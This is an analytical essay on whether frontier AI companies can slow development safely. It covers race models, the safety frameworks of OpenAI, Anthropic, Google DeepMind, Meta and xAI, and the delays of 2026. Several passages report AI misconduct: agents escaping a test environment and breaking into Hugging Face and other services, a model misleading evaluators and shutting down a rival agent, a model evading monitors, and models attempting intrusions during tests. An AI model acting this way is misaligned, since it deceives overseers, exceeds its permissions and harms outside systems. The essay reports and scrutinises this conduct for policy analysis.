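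These figures may understate the lead. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, so the private ones are probably the better guide. The figures also leave out unreleased models, which may be stronger.

Still, rivals do catch up within months, and some do it cheaply. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says that with that earlier model, Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources. It is less clear that rivals would move this fast without a leader to follow. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions complaints that Chinese labs train their systems on the output of American models, which is called distillation. To the extent that this is true, a leader that slows down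 also slows its followers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related objection that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

The claim that others would develop an ability anyway is strong if somebody has already demonstrated that ability, but weaker for the next step beyond the frontier, where the danger is least understood.

### Does a lead buy influence, or time?

In his September essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to the company. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI would do the same. A company far behind the frontier would probably not have influenced its main competitor in this way.

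Anthropic had less influence on the pace itself. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media attacked the idea. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed. A leader's motives can also be questioned. Karpf (2026), who does not want Amodei to set the pace, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down.

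The last premise is the weakest. A lead of three or four months is much shorter than the one or two extra years Amodei hopes for. A company that used all of its lead would get one round of extra testing and then have to release its model, fall behind or persuade others to wait.

A company in the lead would also have to decide that this was the right moment to pause. In Armstrong's model, the race ends when somebody wins, so the leader has no reason to save its lead. Real companies go on to build the next AI system, and a lead used for safety today is not available for a more dangerous system next year. That gives a company a defensible reason to put off the pause each time.

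One company's pause might still slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one company credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's answer to this problem was to make safety something companies compete on, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". A company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, and its rivals copy its practices for fear of losing staff, customers or the goodwill of regulators.

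Customers do have some reason to push companies toward safety. The Civitas Institute argues that a competitive market can favour well-behaved AI if buyers know how the products differ. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI model, and finds that competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the company that supplies the model, as frontier AI companies do, may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. Customers will also pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves, such as leaked data or unreliable answers, which gives companies much less reason to prevent a pandemic that kills strangers.

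Safety practices have spread. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Rivals may have copied Anthropic, but governments were also pressing all three companies at the time. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to produce frameworks.

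The case of the embedded evaluators is clearer, because OpenAI made its promise directly after Anthropic did. But both companies faced the same alarm over AI agents that had attacked outside systems, and Altman said pacing had already been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. The shared pressure explains why OpenAI was ready to promise anything, and Anthropic's example probably influenced what it promised. If so, a company could set an example without being at the very front of the field, as long as regulators and rivals took it seriously.

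Critics reply that a careful company that joins the race is still another strong competitor, whatever its effect on standards. This argument fits several of the models, in which each firm usually hurries more when there are more firms. Amodei has conceded part of the point and now thinks companies must slow the growth of capabilities as well as invest in risk prevention.

Gan's figures suggest that if every lab kept racing but spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%.

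## How do companies' safety frameworks weigh benefit against risk?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. The companies use three different rules to decide whether to go ahead with a model, often within the same document:

- Fixed limit: the company does not release a model with a certain dangerous ability until it has adequate safeguards, however useful the model would be.
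- Marginal risk: the company may release the model if it adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create.
- Open balancing: the company may release the model if it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

The break-even formula openly weighs benefits against risks, while under a fixed limit, benefits don't count once a model crosses it. This makes a fixed limit easier for outsiders to check, but it can also block a release that would do more good than harm.

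### Which harms count?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the second document but not the first. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

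xAI's framework of August 2025 drew the line at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no general figure. It covers "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and for new biological and chemical weapons it uses Covid-19 as the yardstick.

These figures set how large a harm must be, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. That makes it impossible to compare their rules directly with a limit such as the 5% in Jones's model.

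### OpenAI's fixed limit

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it creates a new one.

OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. The promise to halt is the strictest in either company's current rules.

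The biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the one before it, find only a small difference every time, and never cross the threshold. Anthropic similarly uses the AI models of 2023 as a baseline for new weapons.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and can act without the panel. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

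When OpenAI's panel judges safeguards, it considers the model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm, the quality of the safeguards and the danger from other companies' models, but not the model's benefits. The written policy therefore combines a fixed limit with some attention to marginal risk. But the chief executive may accept "any residual risks", with no stated ceiling, and could weigh the benefits in that decision without having to explain it.

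Much also depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that this wording commits OpenAI to little because it specifies so little about the level of assurance required.

That gap became important in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement and released the model two days later.

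OpenAI had evidence for that judgement. Its previous model, running without its usual safeguards, had tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests that tempted it to cheat, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59%. Other safeguards, such as automatic filters and restricted access to the most dangerous functions, were meant to stop harmful requests that the model did not refuse. But the 2025 framework gives no indication of whether a 91.5% refusal rate is enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

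The timing made the judgement harder to trust. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. By 7 August 2026 it had concluded that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. It had paused some training in the meantime, but it was working out what a Critical model required when it already had a model to sell that might be Critical. At that point a company knows the most about the danger, but it also has the strongest reason to set a low standard.

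OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews the company has since added, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The Frontier Governance Framework adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of risks. It sorts most of the risks into three tiers, but no tier requires a particular safeguard or a halt. Instead, OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which it does not define.

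### How Anthropic gave up its promise

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, was also built on a fixed limit. In 2024, Anthropic summarised the rule as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model only if the model was far enough below the next danger threshold, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

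A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions made an exception to this promise. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the American government to act.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole safety policy. The new version lists two sets of measures for each danger: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk reliably low. Anthropic says of the second set, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

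Anthropic's own plan and the industry list differ most on AI that can automate research. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security projects, complete logs of important AI development work and systematic tests of how its models behave. The industry list requires a strong argument that even the best-equipped states could not steal and misuse the model, that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic could complete its own plan and still be unable to make that argument.

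In place of the old promise, Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. In each report, the company must state openly whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

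The thresholds in the July 2026 version differ from OpenAI's in several ways:

| Danger | OpenAI's thresholds | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for people with basic training | Significant help for people with basic training |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can produce a threat without human help | A well-funded team no longer needs one of the few hundred leading specialists |
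| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | None |
| Automated AI research | High: as useful as a strong mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
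| Sabotage by the AI itself | None of its own | The AI has wide access and could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely |

OpenAI would therefore have had to halt work on a model with Astra's hacking skills until it had specified safeguards, but those skills alone would not have crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but the main reason in the policy itself is competition. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

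The argument is sound within its limits, since in the race models a single company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The old limit was also hard to apply, because Anthropic could no longer tell with confidence when it had reached it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of the thresholds for automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than the company would like.

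Critics object first that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company's intentions. He also points out that Anthropic presents the industry list as what it would take to keep people safe, so by its own account it is not doing enough if it does anything less.

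The old footnote strengthens the critics' case because it already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a careless rival got ahead. Anthropic did not need to give up the whole promise to deal with that situation. Before February, it had to show that a rival's conduct justified an exception, but now it can go ahead unless one of a few narrow conditions applies.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The clarification addresses some readers' fear that the new policy ruled out caution, but not critics' complaint that Anthropic is equally free not to pause.

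The dispute was still going on in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode cited the change as one of several signs that Anthropic was behaving like any other company in the race. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including very aggressive filtering of biology requests. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but under the old policy outsiders were supposed to know in advance when it would.

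Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy, five of them in 2026, and not every change loosened it. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to require an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Still, a company can change any limit in these documents by amending the text. Anthropic's amendments need the board's approval, after consultation with the trust. At OpenAI the chief executive normally decides, although the board can step in.

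### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might escape human control. When a model reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse, the company's staff write a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. The limit is formally fixed, but its strictness depends on what that body considers adequate.

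Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and to hold back a model that gave attackers significant help until Meta had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the first promise partly a marginal-risk rule, since a model cannot uniquely enable something that other tools already make possible. Meta also said it would consider benefits as well as risks, and it left the decision to senior leaders.

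xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, and made designated employees responsible for particular risks. It turned some of its limits into test scores. A model could go on sale if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests in a test, and if it lied less than half the time in another test that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. Scores like these are much easier to check than a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently". They also show how weak a precise limit can be, since a model that lied 45% of the time would have passed.

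### What happens if a rival is less careful?

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

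The last condition prevents a complete race to the bottom, because a company that follows it can never become the least careful. But the least careful company still sets the level that the others have to beat. If safeguards were scored out of ten and one rival dropped to two, every company with such a clause could consider dropping from eight to three.

Open-weight models could make this situation common. They trail the best closed models by only a few months, and anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. OpenAI might therefore have grounds to consider the exception less than a year after any closed model crosses a threshold. The condition about overall risk would then be the main protection, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

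Google DeepMind describes its safety measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's policy includes promises for three situations:

- It is clearly ahead, and no rival will soon have a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it still has a significant lead.
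- All the rivals with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic will then match or exceed them, and delay if it has to.
- A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises covers the dangerous situation described in the race models, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Even the first promise may have little effect in practice, because leads are so short. Anthropic also admits that it will often not know enough about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

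### One model, three answers

Suppose a company has a model that can help people with basic training make a known pathogen. Its filters block most dangerous requests but do not meet the company's own standard. The company estimates that releasing the model would create a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 100 deaths on average, but would also save 300 lives by speeding up medical research. These figures are invented.

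Under a fixed limit, the company waits until the filters are good enough. Under a marginal-risk rule it also waits, because nobody else offers this ability, so all of the danger would be new. Under open balancing it releases the model, since 300 is more than 100.

Now suppose a rival already sells a similar model with weaker filters. Most attackers would use the rival's model, so the company's release would add only 5 expected deaths. Most medical researchers already have access to the rival's model too, so the release would save only 3 more lives.

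| Situation | Deaths added | Lives saved | Fixed limit | Marginal risk | Open balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar model exists | 100 | 300 | Wait | Wait | Release |
| A rival sells a similar model | 5 | 3 | Wait | Release | Wait |

In the second situation, a company can easily skew the comparison in its own favor, perhaps without noticing. If it counts only the danger it adds but all the good its model does, it compares 5 deaths with 300 lives saved and goes ahead. To be consistent, it has to subtract what the rival already contributes from both the harm and the benefit. Anthropic's policy requires an analysis of rivals and benefits when the company relies on marginal risk, but it does not require this subtraction.

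Another weakness of the marginal risk rule is that small additions accumulate. Twenty companies could each make a release that adds 5 expected deaths, for a total of 100, and the rule would allow them all. A fixed limit would stop all the releases, but it would also prevent them from saving lives. Open balancing would stop them only if each company estimated its own benefits honestly.

### Who judges the evidence?

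All three rules depend on estimates of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and the company that wants to release the model usually makes those estimates.

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed attempt so far to publish those estimates. ITmedia's Japanese article *Anthropic raises its risk rating for frontier AI by one level* reported that the company had raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that its models act against human intentions, from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In controlled tests, its Claude Mythos 5 model had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and had shut down a rival AI agent when several were made to compete.

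Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating with three claims. The first two are that the models probably don't have strong abilities they could use undetected, and that they probably don't have severe hidden misalignment. The third is that if some models did have such misalignment, Anthropic's monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a section on the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, but the company is not a neutral judge of those benefits.

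METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the misalignment part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

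The argument that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm weakens with each more capable successor. Anthropic will then need to show that its models would not cause such harm, or that its staff would stop them in time. METR found both claims poorly supported. A "low" rating in August 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the risk from models in 2027.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and its comments changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access to private data for a second review in November. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early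 warning threshold in July.

Disagreements over thresholds have practical consequences. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if it both concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and has removed important information from the public report. Its strongest promises about rivals depend on the same threshold. If the company judges that a model falls just short, it avoids the checks that might have shown the judgement to be wrong, unless the trust asks for a review.

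Anthropic also defines the threshold, and in July 2026 it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. This is defensible because steady progress is less alarming than accelerating progress. But a company could then automate much of its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the idea has been hard to turn into a measurable test.

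Self-assessment can still expose problems. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some safety tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but a company that assesses itself can also change the rules it has to meet.

Outside assessment is becoming more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Outside reviewers can embarrass a company and give its board a reason to intervene, but they cannot stop a release. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's evidence is good enough, even after a critical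 review.

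## What have companies given up for safety, and what did it cost them?

Since no outsider can stop a release, the best test of a company's caution is what it does when waiting is expensive. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic several times held back something that they could have used or sold:

| What the company held back | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public access to Mythos-class models | February to June | Safeguards against hacking were not ready |
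| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking skills |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run of this kind | From summer, no end date given | It wanted more evidence that its models behave safely |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | The model fell short in safety tests |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Announced in November, no end date given | Filters against misuse were not good enough |
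| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January, or longer | Better security and alignment |
| Both: findings about cryptography | Announced in December, no end date given | The findings could help attackers |

### Anthropic's restriction on Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February. Because they were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, it gave access only to a small group of partners who work on computer defence. In June, once it had stronger safeguards, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

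The wait gave defenders time to repair their systems before attackers had a tool this strong. Amodei says many companies benefited from this head start, according to Ifeng's Chinese article *Anthropic CEO hits back in a long post* (2026). But an unauthorised group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model in April, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. By October, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Companies that had not repaired their systems by then had lost most of their head start.

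### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services. Amodei said in September that the incident hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. But he considered it a serious warning, because the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could cause a catastrophe.

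OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. When it described these measures on 18 August, it gave no date for starting that run, and it had not yet restarted many of the jobs involving its Astra model.

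OpenAI attributed the delay to the incident and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the highest danger level for hacking in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra took no part in the break-ins and that the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. In this case, a fixed limit that a company had set for itself did cause a delay.

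OpenAI has described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has published only partial figures. Its new monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

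Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after OpenAI said it would slow the model down. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell how late the model was, because the original release date was unclear.

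Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example at first. In August it said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in late July Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in a set of tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It also reports that Anthropic later told investors that four of its models had got into outside systems during security tests. By September, Amodei was asking every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

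### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers like a model that does not give up easily, but it may also try to get around rules that block its task.

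OpenAI's decision in September not to sell a new model was separate from its summer pause, when it stopped some of its training. Its November account of its safety work also mentions the two separately. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in early September that it had recently paused certain internal training. OpenAI probably meant the summer pause, but the article gives no date for the pause.

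OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Customers therefore waited at most two months beyond the planned date.

### Safety reviews before and after training

According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), checks on finished models could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased model. OpenAI has since moved some of its safety work earlier. Altman said in September that the company now prepares a safety case before some reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable (Hindustan Times, *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*).

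In a safety case for a training run, a company might claim that the model cannot reach anything outside the laboratory, and that staff would notice and stop the run if the model tried. If the evidence for either claim is weak, the company has a reason to wait.

Further reviews follow before internal use and before public release, and OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage. During training, it does not yet know how the model will behave, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. Once a model is in use, it needs access to files and tools to do useful work, so isolation offers less protection and the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the product.

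These reviews would catch some problems that a single check before release would miss. But Altman said only that "some" runs get a safety case, and OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, so the company that wants to start a run still decides how much scrutiny the run gets.

### Anthropic's delays in November

Amodei announced several delays in one essay on 30 November, and some news reports mixed them up. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the initial stage of training, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* explains. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to a model's public release.

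However, Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it has improved its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful requests. Anthropic limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January to better protect the new model against theft and improve its alignment. It said no particular incident prompted the decision. Mynavi News, a Japanese site, reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic will delay pretraining further if it is not satisfied with its progress in January. The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and plans to move more than 100 others.

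Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The wait gives people some time to study the model before Anthropic uses it to build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier company. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and that Amodei does not say anyone will check that the company waits the 14 days.

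Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. The delay looks smaller compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could stop all such work for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

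### The cryptography findings

By December both companies were also withholding details of weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They had told the American government about the weaknesses, and in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They see no immediate threat to the public.

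The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement did not announce a pause.

Anthropic has published some of its work in this field. On 30 November it released four papers on encryption that should withstand quantum computers, the same day that The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* mentioned Anthropic was planning an announcement on the subject. Britain's cybersecurity agency says the papers are separate from the unpublished discoveries, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

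A company can keep a model on its own servers, but it cannot stop other researchers from making the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

### What did not slow down

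Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but offered Mythos only to vetted organisations.

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing". This matches the September essay, in which Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But it also means Anthropic's customers would hardly have noticed a difference that autumn.

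Anthropic's prospectus helps explain why. In it, the company told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", Wang and Soni report for Reuters. They also report that safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. That is close to the 5% that Gan assumes in modeling labs in an all-out race.

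Google and Meta kept releasing models at a fast pace. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The trade publication PYMNTS headlined its story on OpenAI's August pause *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In October Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Zuckerberg had responded to Amodei's September essay by telling the labs to police themselves, without asking for permission or forming a cartel.

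In the race models, rivals slow down only partly when one company holds back. Google and Meta might have moved even faster without the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, but their releases show no sign of a slowdown.

### What did the delays cost, and what did they achieve?

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown they will accept delays of several weeks, and about four months in the case of Mythos. These delays are all much shorter than the one or two extra years Amodei hopes for.

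Most of the decisions followed an incident, a disappointing test or the discovery of a dangerous ability. The exception is Anthropic's pretraining delay, which the company describes as a precaution. Waiting for signs of danger makes sense if they appear before the harm does, but OpenAI learned of the problem from a real break-in at Hugging Face.

Most public information about what AI companies have given up for safety comes from the companies themselves, which have a reason to make their sacrifices sound large. They mention paused projects, extra computing power and a smaller lead, but they have not said how much revenue they lost.

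Anthropic's share price is an unclear guide to how investors judged the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI, so investors were evidently not alarmed. But Tech Trenches points out that some index funds had to buy the shares that day, and The Business Times adds that the shares were recovering from a fall the week before. Investors could also have known about the delay since October, when Anthropic mentioned it in its prospectus.

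Nobody has shown what the delays achieved. To judge the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, an outsider would need to compare its test results with its successor's. For Mythos, it would help to know how many dangerous flaws the partners repaired before June. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which is evidence of effort but does not show how much harder its models are to steal.

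A short delay could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Take the earlier example of a superintelligence with a 20% chance of killing everyone. About seven million people die of ordinary causes in six weeks, so delaying the launch by six weeks would save lives on average if it removed more than about 0.4% of that risk. But this assumes that the whole world waits, not just one company.

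### Were the delays publicity?

Sceptics suspect that the companies advertise danger to sell their products and shares. When a company warns that a model is too powerful to release, it also tells customers and investors how powerful the model is. Tech Trenches traces the habit to 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, and argues that every warning in 2026 came around the time of a product launch or a financing event. Amodei's September essay, for example, appeared about two months before Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market listing.

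The sceptics also note that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the actual one. Embedded evaluators could in principle check these dates, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

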